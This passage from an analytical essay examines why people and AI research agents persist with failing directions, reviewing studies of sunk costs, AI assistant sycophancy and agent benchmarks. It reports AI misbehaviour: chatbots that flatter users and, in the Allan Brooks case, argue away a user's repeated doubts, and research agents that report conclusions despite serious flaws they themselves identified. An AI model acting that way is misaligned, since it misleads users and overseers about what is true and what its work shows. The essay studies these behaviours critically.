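The Association for Psychological Science's *How Other People's Investments Can Elicit the Sunk-Cost Fallacy* describes several of the scenarios. In one, participants imagined being full after a few bites of a very rich cheesecake that they or a friend had bought, either for $15 at a local bakery or for $60 at one 45 minutes away. People were more likely to finish the slice if the cake had cost more, including when the friend had paid. Another experiment also supported the effect, using scenarios about cello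 lessons and a research project at an airline.

The effect does not seem to come from politeness, which would be a good reason to finish a friend's expensive cake. It was no weaker when the buyer was less close to the participant, and in one version the buyer was a stranger. It also did not depend on whether other people would see the choice. Olivola's participants responded to imagined situations, but *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* found an effect of a partner's effort in an actual task.

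In *Vicarious Entrapment*, Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009) reached a different conclusion about closeness. They gave students a version of Staw's task in which someone else had made the failing investment. Students asked to imagine that person's thoughts and feelings put more money into the failing division than students asked to stay objective. Economics students also invested more after writing about working with others than after writing about working alone. The three experiments had only 55, 54 and 33 participants, so Olivola's much larger samples deserve more weight. The two findings may also be compatible, since imagining someone's point of view is different from being told they are a friend.

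A language model's suggestion takes almost no effort to produce, so the battery team itself incurred most of the sunk costs. Olivola's result matters more for whoever takes over the project. A new postdoc who had no part in choosing moisture may still want to justify the chamber. A lab that receives a month of experiments from a research agent may also be reluctant to discard them. But people made all the investments in Olivola's scenarios, and people may care less about wasting a machine's effort.

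### Discounting advice to continue

The team may also ask the model that proposed the direction whether to continue with it. Experiments with human advisers suggest that its answer will affect the decision even if the team distrusts it. In *The impact of biased information and corresponding meta-information on escalating commitment* (Schultze and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), participants decided what to do about a failing project. They invested more when experts recommended continuing and less when experts recommended withdrawing.

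In two further experiments, Schultze and Schulz-Hardt warned participants about the experts. A warning that the advice might be biased reduced its influence. Participants also relied on the advice less when they knew for certain that the experts were trying to manipulate them, but they did not ignore it completely.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 40 percent chance that moisture is to blame, and it consults an adviser who recommends continuing with 90 percent of good directions and 60 percent of bad ones. A recommendation to continue should raise the team's estimate to 50 percent, because the adviser is as likely to be endorsing a good direction (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36) as a bad one (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36). If the team knows the adviser would recommend continuing whatever the facts, it should give the advice no weight and keep its estimate at 40 percent. By that standard, the participants corrected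 too little.

These advisers were experts with a motive, and people may respond differently to software. A general notice that an AI system can make mistakes is also less informative than the warnings in these experiments, because it leaves out that the mistakes tend to favour continuing. A user who reads only that notice has no particular reason to discount encouragement more than criticism.

### What observers reward

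A team may also continue because colleagues would think less of them for stopping. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, asked people to judge someone who either persisted with a doubtful project or dropped it. One experiment used Arkes and Blumer's radar-proof plane scenario. When the company had spent $10 million, observers rated a chief executive who finished the plane as more competent than one who stopped, by 4.08 to 3.46 on a five-point scale. When the company had spent nothing, they preferred the executive who declined to invest.

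Observers may have thought that finishing was the better decision because the plane was 90 percent complete. Another of Umphres's scenarios is harder to explain that way. Casey, ill in a hotel bed, is bored five minutes into a film. When the film had cost $19.95, observers rated Casey as more competent for watching to the end (3.30) than for changing the channel (3.07). When it was free, they rated Casey as more competent for changing the channel. The differences are small, but the film was equally boring in both cases.

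Umphres also tested whether people would reward persistence with money. In an experiment, 925 people could each share a 20-cent bonus with a supposed decision-maker. After a large earlier investment, they gave away 34 percent of the bonus if the decision-maker had persisted and 27 percent if not, so those who persisted got 26 percent more. A replication with 622 people found a difference of 20 percent.

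In this experiment, the decision-maker had taken over after someone else made the first investment. People still paid less to those who quit, even though quitting did not mean admitting their own mistake. The battery team's leader may therefore gain little by explaining that the idea came from a model. This is an inference, because Umphres did not tell anyone that an AI had proposed the plane.

A follow-up makes the effect of a public defence less certain. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that observers entrusted more money to people who escalated (60 percent of their stake, versus 47 percent for those who did not). But among 1,589 decision-makers, those who knew an observer would see their choice were no more likely to escalate than those who chose in private. Dorison and colleagues suggest that people may already have absorbed what others will think of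 them. The observer was an anonymous online partner, though, and a scientist who has argued for a hypothesis in front of colleagues has more to lose.

### Who gets the blame after a failure

Having a model to blame can make it easier for a team to quit only if the team does blame it, and the evidence that people do this is mixed. A 2025 study by Brailsford, Vetere and Velloso looked at how people assign responsibility when they use everyday AI systems. According to the summary in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), people tended to share responsibility for good outcomes with the AI but to hold a single party, sometimes the AI and sometimes the human, responsible for bad ones.

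Parakh and Feigh studied a harder case, in which people learn the outcome only after following or rejecting advice from two AI systems many times. They analysed 26 people who each played six rounds of a naval battle game. In each round, players had five aircraft and up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and another how many to use in attack. Players saw their final score at the end of the round.

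Defence timing affected the score most. Players did better if they launched defenders late and one by one, but the defence adviser favoured launching them early and together. After bad rounds, players who had attacked early, as the attack adviser recommended, often switched to attacking late, although attack timing affected the score less. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong adviser.

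The evidence for that conclusion is thin. The researchers inferred blame from changes in play, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players said how much they trusted each adviser. A player might attack later just to keep aircraft in reserve. The main analysis of attack timing also covers only players who had kept the same defence from one round to the next. In the wider data, players whose defence had matched the defence adviser's recommendation were among the most likely to change their strategy after a bad round.

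The game does show how people can respond to a failure by changing something that matters little, and a research project has many such things to change. When the dry samples cracked, the battery team could have questioned the model's hypothesis, its own protocol or the sensor. It chose the sensor, which was the easiest to fix and left the direction intact. A team can therefore readily blame a machine without blaming the model that proposed the idea.

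### What this means for someone who adopts an AI's idea

The source of an idea probably matters most at the start, when the user has only read the model's suggestion and has not yet chosen it or put any work into it. After several weeks, they have chosen the direction, shaped it and perhaps argued for it, so they have most of the same reasons to persist as they would with their own idea. If so, labelling a direction "AI-suggested" would be a weak safeguard by then, and in the first week it might lead people to drop a good idea too early.

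No experiment described here follows anyone through that whole sequence. The poker players never got to accept or refuse advice, the ownership studies did not give people a failing project, and Olivola and Umphres studied costs and reputations without involving an AI. Researchers have started to study the question more directly. Barkett and colleagues cite a 2025 conference paper by von Weinrich, Schmidt and Flatten on how advice from algorithms affects escalation, and their own experiments test, among other things, whether a language model treats investments it inherited differently from those it made.

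A full test could borrow from the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, in which researchers carried out ideas that were not their own. The experimenters would give everyone the same ideas, some sound and some flawed, and tell half the researchers that a model had proposed them and half that a colleague had. Within each half, some would choose their idea from a list and others would be assigned one. Everyone would then get the same early results and a paid alternative to switch to. Including sound ideas would show whether researchers who believed an idea came from a model were better at recognizing flaws or only quicker to quit.

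## How an AI assistant's behaviour changes when people quit

After the battery team adopts the moisture idea, it keeps asking the model questions, such as why the dry samples cracked, how to recalibrate the sensor and what to test next. The answers can change how likely success looks, what the next step costs and how attractive the alternatives seem, which are the quantities in the forward-looking benchmark. The team will quit at a better time if the answers make its estimates more accurate, but too late if they only make them rosier and too early if they only make them gloomier.

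Few experiments on AI assistance measure quitting. Most measure how confident people feel, how much they revise or how well they perform, so the effect on quitting is an inference for several of the features below.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with or praise the user more than the evidence warrants. Ordinary models do this without being told to. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave GPT-5.4-mini questions on which the user had already stated a view. On one set of questions, its answers matched the user's view 71.7 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent expected from a neutral model.

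An AI assistant that agrees with people could delay their quitting by keeping them optimistic. *The critical point*, from the Project Management Institute, lists optimism among the four causes that researchers most often link to escalation.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) argue in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that an agreeable assistant can also mislead a perfectly logical user without stating anything false. Suppose a user is trying to find a hidden rule for sets of three numbers. They think "even numbers that go up by two" and "any even numbers" are equally likely, and they ask for another example. Suppose also that one in ten random sets of even numbers goes up by two. If the user takes 8-10-12 to be a random example of the hidden rule, it is ten times as likely under the narrow rule, so their confidence in that rule should rise from 50 to 91 percent. A second such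 example would raise it to 99 percent. But an assistant that picks examples to suit the user's guess would have offered 8-10-12 under either rule, so the user's confidence should stay at 50 percent.

Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people and GPT-5.1. Everyone started with the numbers 2-4-6, and the true rule was "all even numbers". In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

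| How the assistant chose examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The uninstructed assistant had about the same effect as the one told to confirm people's guesses. Random examples made people much less sure of their guesses, which was appropriate for the many who were wrong. These examples could never contradict the true rule, so they gave no one a reason to drop a correct guess. The task took about five minutes and nothing depended on it, so it can't show what happens when people have spent weeks on an idea.

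In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to research. They asked 24 undergraduates to repair two faulty machine-learning programs, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. The students worked on one program with a chatbot that endorsed their misconceptions and on the other with a chatbot that corrected them. On average, they achieved 4.8 percent of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot and 49.3 percent with the correcting one.

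The students brought misconceptions to both chatbots at similar rates, but they spent more of their time following bad advice when the chatbot agreed with them. One student asked a question based on a misconception, received irrelevant code and encouragement, and then spent several exchanges trying to make the code run. Only 7 of the 24 students described a difference between the chatbots related to sycophancy, and some blamed their own questions for the poor results.

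This experiment probably overstates what a less agreeable assistant can do for a research team. A separate model with access to the solutions flagged each misconception, and nobody has the solutions to an open research question. At least one student also rejected an accurate diagnosis and then rated the chatbot as unreliable.

An assistant can also repeat a user's mistakes as advice. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026), people ranked items in a survival exercise and then consulted an AI assistant. The more wrong items they had chosen at first, the more wrong items the assistant recommended. People whose errors the assistant repeated did worse in their final rankings. A lesson in AI literacy had no significant effect on final accuracy.

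Naveed and Fain's user studies, from November 2026, give weaker support to the idea that sycophancy stops people revising their opinions. In these studies, 200 people discussed three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One question was whether a four-day week should become standard. One version of the model had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, one had no special instructions, and the other two had instructions to be sycophantic, one mildly and one strongly. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37 percent of discussions, and the version they talked to made no significant difference.

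Confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the accuracy-first version, 9.7 percent with the strongly sycophantic version and 3.6 percent with the uninstructed one. If agreement alone protects confidence, it is hard to explain why confidence fell more often with the sycophantic version than with the uninstructed one. The overall difference between versions also narrowly missed significance after a correction for testing many outcomes.

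In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the assistant's feedback. Those who used the accuracy-first version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who used the mildly sycophantic one, but their final emails were no better. No one in either study had a failing project to give up.

Users liked the accuracy-first version least. They gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the uninstructed version, and rated it less respectful. A team free to choose its assistant may therefore choose one that keeps the team confident.

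### Explanations for a bad result

When the dry samples cracked, the battery team blamed the sensor. An assistant can supply many more explanations like this, such as a leak in the chamber or samples that absorbed water in storage. Each is plausible, and some bad results do have innocent causes. A team working alone would eventually run out of explanations or become embarrassed by them, but an assistant can produce another whenever someone asks.

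Each new explanation for a bad result risks fully restoring the team's hope. Suppose that after the result the team thinks there is a 60 percent chance that moisture is not to blame, a 30 percent chance that the sensor was faulty, and a 10 percent chance that something else spoiled the test. If it checks the sensor and finds nothing wrong, the chance that moisture is not to blame rises to 60/70, or 86 percent, which leaves 14 percent for all other explanations combined. If the assistant then suggests that the samples absorbed water in storage, the probability of that explanation must come out of the 14 percent. A team that gives it a fresh 30 percent, and does the same for each explanation after it, will never lower its hopes enough to stop.

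No experiment here isolates this feature. Schultze and colleagues found that people were biased towards reinvesting. Those people would presumably welcome a ready explanation, but none of them had an AI system to provide one.

### Polished output and cheap next steps

People put more money into projects that seem nearly finished, and an AI assistant can make a project seem nearly finished at any stage. It can draft the battery team's introduction, methods section and figures by week four, leaving a gap for the decisive experiment. The draft may look 90 percent complete even though moisture is no more likely to be the cause than before.

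This is an inference from the completion effect in people, since none of the experiments varied how finished an assistant's output looked and then counted how many people quit. Lee and colleagues found that agents can write complete papers around methods that have failed their own tests, so a finished paper is poor evidence that the idea works.

Very short next steps are harder to judge because their shortness is partly a good reason to continue. If an explanation of the cracking is worth 30 weeks of work, or about 1,200 hours, a one-hour analysis is expected to justify its hour if it has better than a 1 in 1,200 chance of producing that explanation. Almost any suggestion meets that threshold, but looking into cooling might be a better use of the hour. A team that accepts a hundred one-hour suggestions has spent 100 hours without deciding whether to keep investigating moisture.

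The best evidence on persistence comes from the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), in which people worked on fraction problems and could skip any of them without penalty. For the first 12 problems, some participants could ask GPT-5, which had the solutions, and they skipped fewer problems than people without it. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it skipped 20 percent, compared with 11 percent for those who had never had it.

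That comparison may exaggerate the effect, because weaker participants could pass the study's entry criterion with the AI's help. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this problem. The difference in skipping was smaller, 10 percent versus 7 percent, and was not significant. Among people who said they mainly asked the AI for answers, the skipping rate was 13 percent, but they chose to use it that way and may have differed from the others to begin with.

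Having the assistant therefore kept people going, and losing it may have made them give up sooner. The problems were solvable and the participants had shown they could do basic fractions, so many of those who skipped problems probably quit too early. A research team could also give up too early when its work moves from tasks the assistant can do, like writing analysis code, to ones it can't, like making samples.

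### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

The well-documented case of Allan Brooks, a recruiter who lives near Toronto, shows all four of these features. Brooks, who had no history of mental illness, spent 300 hours over 21 days in May 2025 developing a supposed mathematical discovery with ChatGPT. These figures come from DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a reprint of an August 2025 New York Times report.

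*Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) describes how Brooks's exchange with ChatGPT developed. He asked it about pi after watching a video with his son, and then wondered whether numbers might change over time. The chatbot praised this as an idea that advanced thinkers were only beginning to reach. It suggested that he name the theory, write a thesis, apply the theory to a classic computing problem and file a patent. Brooks couldn't program, so it guided him through the code step by step. Eventually it claimed that they had broken modern encryption, urged him to warn government agencies and drafted the documents for doing so.

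Brooks had doubts throughout and asked for a reality check more than 50 times. On 13 May he asked whether the theory existed only inside their conversation, and ChatGPT replied with several paragraphs arguing that it was real. When his brother said Brooks was having delusions, ChatGPT explained why the brother might think so and argued that he was wrong.

He wrote to security agencies and cryptographers, but almost nobody answered. He also asked Google's chatbot, Gemini, which replied that he would be a genius on a historic scale if the theory were viable. He later realized that his prompts had been leading.

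A differently worded question ended Brooks's belief in the discovery. By 24 May, dozens of junior researchers had ignored him, as famous ones had, and he found the junior researchers' silence harder to explain. He opened a new conversation with Gemini, described the discovery as a hypothetical and asked how likely it was to be wrong. Gemini put the chance that it was real at "approaching 0%". For half an hour Brooks copied each chatbot's replies to the other, until ChatGPT replied that none of it was real.

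The case is one example of how these features can combine, so it can't establish how often they do. Journalists reported it because it was extreme, and Brooks is now suing OpenAI. Unlike a research team, he had no way to check the mathematics himself. No one can tell how much the neutral wording contributed, because he had also started a new conversation and become more doubtful since he first asked Gemini.

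### Neutral advice on the decision

Some controlled evidence indicates that a user's wording affects an assistant's verdict. In one of Naveed and Fain's benchmarks, the uninstructed model reviewed the same poems, arguments and mathematical work with and without a comment from the user. When the user wrote that they really liked the work, the feedback was more positive in 94.7 percent of the comparisons that were not ties. For the accuracy-first version, the figure was still 65.2 percent. A researcher who asks "I really like this direction, should we continue?" is likely to get a more positive answer than one who asks only "Should we continue?"

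Neutral advice could lead people to quit sooner by drawing their attention to future costs and benefits. Marx, Ampel and Lazarine (2021), in *The Role of AI Agents for De-Escalating Commitment in Digital Innovation Projects*, proposed a randomized experiment on whether an AI decision aid reduces escalation, but published only the design. The closest completed test is the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), a trial with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States.

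In the trial's sunk-cost scenario, people imagined they had booked a hotel room for their club's annual meeting, then been offered a better room at a library for free. Half had already paid the hotel a nonrefundable $300. The others had paid a $30 deposit and still owed $270. Without AI, people in the $300 group were 29 percentage points more likely to keep the hotel than those in the $30 group. The gap was 16 points among people who first saw advice from an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

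The library was the better choice in both versions, and the advice emphasized this. BIT's regression implies that the share of people who kept the hotel fell with the advice from about 52 to 32 percent in the $300 version and from about 23 to 16 percent in the $30 version.

The form of the advice mattered. A second group could choose whether to consult the assistant, and a third had to consult one that asked reflective questions and gave no answers. Neither group had a significantly smaller gap than people without AI. In the $30 version, people who got the reflective questions kept the hotel slightly more often than people without AI.

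The effect also did not last after BIT removed the assistant. BIT then asked everyone how likely they were to go to a film with terrible reviews, for which half had already bought a ticket. The sunk-cost gap did not differ significantly between the groups.

The trial's main weakness is that people dropped out at different rates across the groups. Consulting the assistant took time, and only 70 percent of the group that saw advice finished, compared with 94 percent of the group without AI. The figures were 83 percent for optional use and 65 percent for reflective questions. Random assignment makes groups similar at the start, but they can become different if the assistant leads a particular kind of person to quit.

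Suppose 100 people start the $300 version in each group and drop out at those rates. Without AI, 94 finish and about 49 keep the hotel. With AI advice, 70 finish and about 23 keep it. If the 24 extra people who left had all stayed and kept the hotel, the advice group would have had 47 out of 94 keeping it, almost the same as the group without AI. That assumption is extreme, but BIT's worst-case analysis also found that the sunk-cost result could shrink substantially or reverse.

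The scenario also mixes past and future costs. People who had paid $300 could use the hotel at no further cost, while the others still had to pay $270. This gave the second group a stronger reason to switch, so the 29-point gap overstates the effect of past spending alone.

For a team following an AI-suggested direction, the trial's most important limit is that this assistant had not proposed the hotel. Its instructions contained only the scenario, which already included a better alternative, the library. The battery team's model would be judging its own suggestion, with weeks of notes about moisture in its context and no better alternative supplied. The trial suggests that an AI system can help people drop a bad plan that came from elsewhere, but it did not test whether a system can help them drop a plan it suggested itself.

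Barkett and colleagues tested AI advice without human participants. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini a version of Staw's task in which an executive had put money into a division that then declined, and asked it to judge the executive's next plan. It supported putting more into the failing division in 0 of 500 trials, but it supported moving the money to the other division in only 12.6 percent. When the first choice had done well, it supported staying in 5.6 percent of trials and moving the money away in 85.8 percent. The model was therefore not simply following the evidence, and a team that took its advice would abandon many successful directions.

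### Alternatives and fresh starts

A team often stays with a poor direction because it has no better option, and an AI assistant can suggest alternatives within minutes. It can also make switching easier by rewriting analysis code or drafting a new protocol. Both raise the value of the best alternative in the forward-looking benchmark, so switching can become the right decision even when the team has learned nothing new about its current direction.

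In the case where moisture still has a 40 percent chance, its net value is seven weeks of work. Suppose cooling also has a 40 percent chance, and that chance is worth 12 weeks, but testing it would take six. Its net value is then six weeks, so the team should stay with moisture. If an assistant cuts the testing time to four weeks, cooling's net value rises to eight weeks, and the team should switch.

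None of the experiments described here tests whether people quit sooner when the alternatives take less time. BIT offered the library to everyone, so its trial can't show what difference an alternative makes. How much time an assistant saves also depends on the field. It can cut days from a computational project, but the battery team would still need weeks to make new samples.

This feature could easily lead people to quit too early. A new idea has no bad results yet, so it tends to look better than one that does. In the experiment by Si, Hashimoto and Yang, AI-generated ideas lost more of their appeal than human ones once researchers carried them out. A team that compares a tested direction with a new AI suggestion at face value will switch too often.

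### Early warnings

Software can also track a project and warn when it is going wrong. This should lead people to quit sooner, since the warning may come before anyone on the team wants to raise the problem. But it could also lead them to quit later if they take the lack of a warning as proof that all is well.

For *Understanding project managers' behaviour when using artificial intelligence for project control*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Southampton, Kockum (2025) interviewed 22 project managers who had used AI to monitor projects. Kockum proposes a "Wait Effect" to explain why some escalated their commitment while using AI, and an "Override AI bias" to explain why some de-escalated. Kockum names several influences on these patterns, including how unique the project is and whether the AI can explain its analysis.

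The first interviews in *Thesis all qualitative interview transcripts* date from early 2020 and cover AI systems that analysed schedules and costs. One manager described a tool that warned when tasks might run late but could not suggest solutions, so the team had to find them. The same manager admitted to being in denial when a project was failing. Another said the tool "assures us that everything is okay until it notifies me that something isn't", which could lead managers to wait.

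Neither a warning nor its absence should be enough to decide whether to stop a project. Suppose 30 percent of projects are failing, and a tool flags 80 percent of those and 20 percent of the sound ones. A flagged project then has a 63 percent chance of failing, so stopping at every warning would end many sound projects. An unflagged project still has about a 10 percent chance of failing.

The interviews are useful for ideas about how people respond to warnings, but they can't establish how large the effects are, because there was no comparison group and managers were recalling their own behaviour. The word "escalation" is also ambiguous, because one manager used it for any project that needed extra attention, whether or not anyone was persisting for bad reasons. Tools of this kind measure progress against a plan, but a research project can be on schedule while testing a false hypothesis.

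### The features compared

The table rates the evidence for each feature's effect on when people quit, which is often weaker than the evidence for its effect on confidence or performance.

| Feature | Likely effect on quitting | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Delays it | Moderate for keeping people attached to wrong ideas (Batista and Griffiths; Bo and colleagues), but Naveed and Fain found no effect on how often people changed their opinions. No direct test of quitting |
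| Ready explanations for bad results | Delays it | Weak: a plausible mechanism and the Brooks case |
| Polished interim output | Delays it | Weak: inferred from the completion effect in people |
| Very cheap next steps | Delays it while the assistant is available, and may hasten it afterwards | Weak to moderate: experiments by Liu and colleagues on short, solvable problems |
| Cheap restarts and alternatives | Hastens it, sometimes too much | Weak: follows from the forward-looking benchmark, with no direct test |
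| Neutral advice on the decision | Hastens it when the plan is bad | Moderate at best: one large trial by BIT, with uneven drop-out and a plan the AI had not proposed |
| Early-warning analysis | Could go either way | Weak: 22 interviews by Kockum, with no comparison group |

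## Why AI research agents seldom abandon a direction

In long research tasks, AI agents readily drop individual hypotheses, sometimes after only a weak test, but they seldom go back to the research question and try a different approach, even with most of their budget left. This may seem surprising, because an agent, unlike the battery team, has no conference talk to defend or dry chamber to justify.

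### Two agents with six days each

The most detailed evidence comes from two "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). In each, an agent works on the central question of a paper that is not yet public, so it can't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper have spent months on the question, and they grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

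Both papers were submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One studied the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other presented a detector for changes in the input data of a model that makes predictions from tables. Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in credit for calls to the model, a separate GPU allowance, and web access.

The authors rejected both agents' papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the detector paper 1. The agents ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, so engineering was not the problem. Their first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

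The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and a comparison of three methods. It tried one method, saw some positive results and settled on it after 5 hours, without testing the others. The detector agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never changed its approach again. Instead, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper about this negative result. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called that inference a "proof by example" fallacy.

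Six failed tests are weak evidence that nothing works if each test often misses a working approach. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six approaches independently had a 25 percent chance of working, so the chance that at least one worked was 82 percent. If each test detects a working approach only 40 percent of the time, then after six failures there is still a 67 percent chance that at least one works. If each test detects a working approach 90 percent of the time, that chance falls to 18 percent. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents relied on small or artificial data sets and underpowered experiments. The detector agent may therefore have given up on its approaches too early and then held on too long to the conclusion that nothing would work.

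After agents in pilot runs settled on a direction too soon, Kirgis and colleagues barred agents from writing a paper in the first 48 hours. However, a subagent (a helper that the main agent starts for part of the job) could lift this restriction by rating the exploration as sufficient. This left the decision to an AI system, with no clear reason to expect the subagent to be more patient than the main agent, and both agents still committed early.

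### Bad reviews without a restart

The agents had plenty of warning. Another subagent, which saw only the finished paper and a conference review form, reviewed each draft and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside AI reviewing tools, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents cited that tool in their final reports.

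The AI reviewers raised many of the problems that the human graders later did, but they listed the fatal ones alongside minor ones. It is also unclear how good these reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

The agents could have started again by giving the question to a subagent that knew nothing of the failed attempts, but they rarely used subagents this way. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent. The credit had no other use, so they would have lost almost nothing by trying again, and by the forward-looking benchmark another attempt needed only a small chance of success to be worthwhile. Their failure to restart is therefore easier to call a mistake than most human cases, where the money could have gone to something else.

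The assignment may have contributed, because it required a paper and didn't let the agents report that they had found no good answer. That gave them a reason to turn their failures into a paper about failure. It doesn't fully excuse them, since a second attempt could also have produced a paper. When the researchers added the sixth day, the personas agent did try a new method in a nine-hour test. The method failed, and by then there was little time for anything else.

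To see whether the model or its software had caused the failures, Kirgis and colleagues gave the detector question to GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. They report that nearly all of them reappeared. But this agent spent most of its credit moving between hypotheses before it began to scale one up. It ran out of credit after just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. The rerun supports the finding that agents manage research budgets badly, but provides little evidence that they commit too early.

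The study covers only two questions. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that a person might have backtracked sooner, but this is untested because no human researcher attempted either question in six days. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. The research team disagrees about the cause. Some members blame a lack of creativity, and others blame "epistemic lock-in", in which an agent cannot get past its first way of seeing a problem.

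### How common is it?

Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, studied many more runs in less depth. They turned 100 published papers into research tasks and gave each task to eight combinations of model and agent software, for 800 runs. An AI judge with access to the code, data and logs labelled each run's failures from a list of 45 types. One type is frame-lock, in which an agent gets stuck in a narrow set of hypotheses.

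In one example, an agent using Qwen3.7-Max worked on how batteries degrade. It found the published study behind its task and noted that the study's method, fitting curves to voltage measurements, had worked. But it chose to study how three kinds of degradation depend on operating conditions, and built a physical model to do so. The agent predicted that the dominant kind would change with conditions, but in the model one kind dominated throughout. The agent kept its original question and looked for transitions within that one kind. When it reviewed its own work, it criticized a secondary result but never considered whether it had chosen the right question.

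The agent kept its framing after its own prediction had failed, which is a stronger sign of frame-lock than choosing a different question from the published paper. Choosing a different question isn't necessarily a mistake, since the tasks described an unresolved problem and left the method open, while the scoring compared the agent's conclusions with the paper's.

Fei and colleagues' published shares imply that the judge found frame-lock in roughly a quarter of the runs. Persisting on a dead-end path, tinkering with minor settings and stopping early together account for only about 3 percent of all labels. Much more commonly, in 82.5 percent of runs, the agent found a serious flaw and reported the conclusion anyway.

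One of these runs compared a simple model with a neural network for forecasting a building's heating and cooling load. The agent reported that the simple model's error was 22.4 percent lower. But the network had barely learned anything: it explained less than 8 percent of the variation in the data. In its own review, the agent called the main finding "uninterpretable", yet the paper's abstract opened with the 22.4 percent. The agent could easily have retrained the network or added a trivial forecast for comparison.

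Easy progress can also draw an agent away from what matters. Another agent had six problems to solve, and its score was their average. One problem scored −12.1, which pulled the average down to −2.03. The agent correctly identified this as the main problem, made one unsuccessful attempt at it and decided that it lacked enough data. It then improved a problem it was already doing well on, which raised the average to −1.96. Moving on was sensible if the data were insufficient, but improving the worst score by a single point would have raised the average more than twice as much.

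Fei and colleagues argue that self-review changes little because nothing obliges the agent to act on it. Agent software could block a report until the agent fixed any flaw it had identified. That would not help with frame-lock, because the software can't flag a second hypothesis that the agent never wrote down.

These frequencies are rough. The judge agreed fairly well with human experts on 50 runs that both labelled (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but Fei and colleagues consider the labels for frame-lock and similar failures less reliable than the rest. The runs also had fixed budgets, so some agents may have lacked the time to start again, and the study had no human comparison group.

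Newer models may do better, but they still tend to rely on their first attempts. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November 2026 test of six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organization that studies AI progress. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Against that standard, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. The leading models had averaged 65 percent in an earlier round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

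On the research tasks in Epoch's November test, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with these habits would probably be slow to leave a poor direction. But the test did not put the models in a failing project, so it didn't measure how often they would stay in one.

### What a record of dead ends does

An agent might persist with a direction because its record is full of one idea, because the record is long, or because it did the work itself. Observing whole projects can't separate these causes, but an experiment in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) does.

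Researchers created small fictional worlds, each with 19 to 29 short documents that an agent could search. In one, the agent must find which organization the curator of the Norwick Trials founded. One path leads through a delegation to the curator, Dagny Hollman, and then to the answer, Cobalt Laboratories. Another starts from the organizing committee and never reaches the answer.

Before the agent began, the researchers put ten searches along the dead-end path into its context, formatted like the agent's own work. For comparison, they ran the agent with no history and with a neutral history. The neutral history also had ten searches, in the same format and of nearly the same length, but they returned irrelevant documents. The agent then had 12 actions of its own. The researchers counted it as switching if at least one of its searches returned mostly documents from the productive path.

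Let *p*₀, *p*ₙ and *p*ₔ be the shares of runs that switched after no history, a neutral history and a dead-end history. The total drop in switching then splits into two parts:

*p*₀ − *p*ₔ = (*p*₀ − *p*ₙ) + (*p*ₙ − *p*ₔ)

The first bracket is the effect of the record's length, and the second is the effect of the dead-end record's content. For Qwen3-Next, the three shares were 100, 87 and 23.5 percent, so length accounted for 13 percentage points of the 76.5-point drop and content for 63.5.

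Qwen3-Next was an extreme case. The other eight models always switched after a neutral history, so the length of the history alone had no effect on them. The dead-end history reduced their switching by between 0 percentage points (MiniMax M2.5) and 17.4 (GLM-5), with Claude Opus 5 at 15. Dead-end work can therefore make a model less likely to switch for reasons other than length, but most models still switched in more than 80% of runs.

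That result seems hard to reconcile with the shadow evaluations, in which neither agent restarted. One reason may be that a single productive search counted as a switch, which is a much smaller step than abandoning a half-written paper. Ten searches are also very few compared with several days of work, and the experiment can't show how a much longer record would affect an agent's choice.

The wording of the message that followed the inserted searches may have exaggerated the effect. It asked the agent to continue its investigation from where it had left off, which a model that follows instructions closely could take as an instruction to stay on the same path. The history also showed searches that had led nowhere, which is weaker evidence of failure than the battery team's cracked dry samples.

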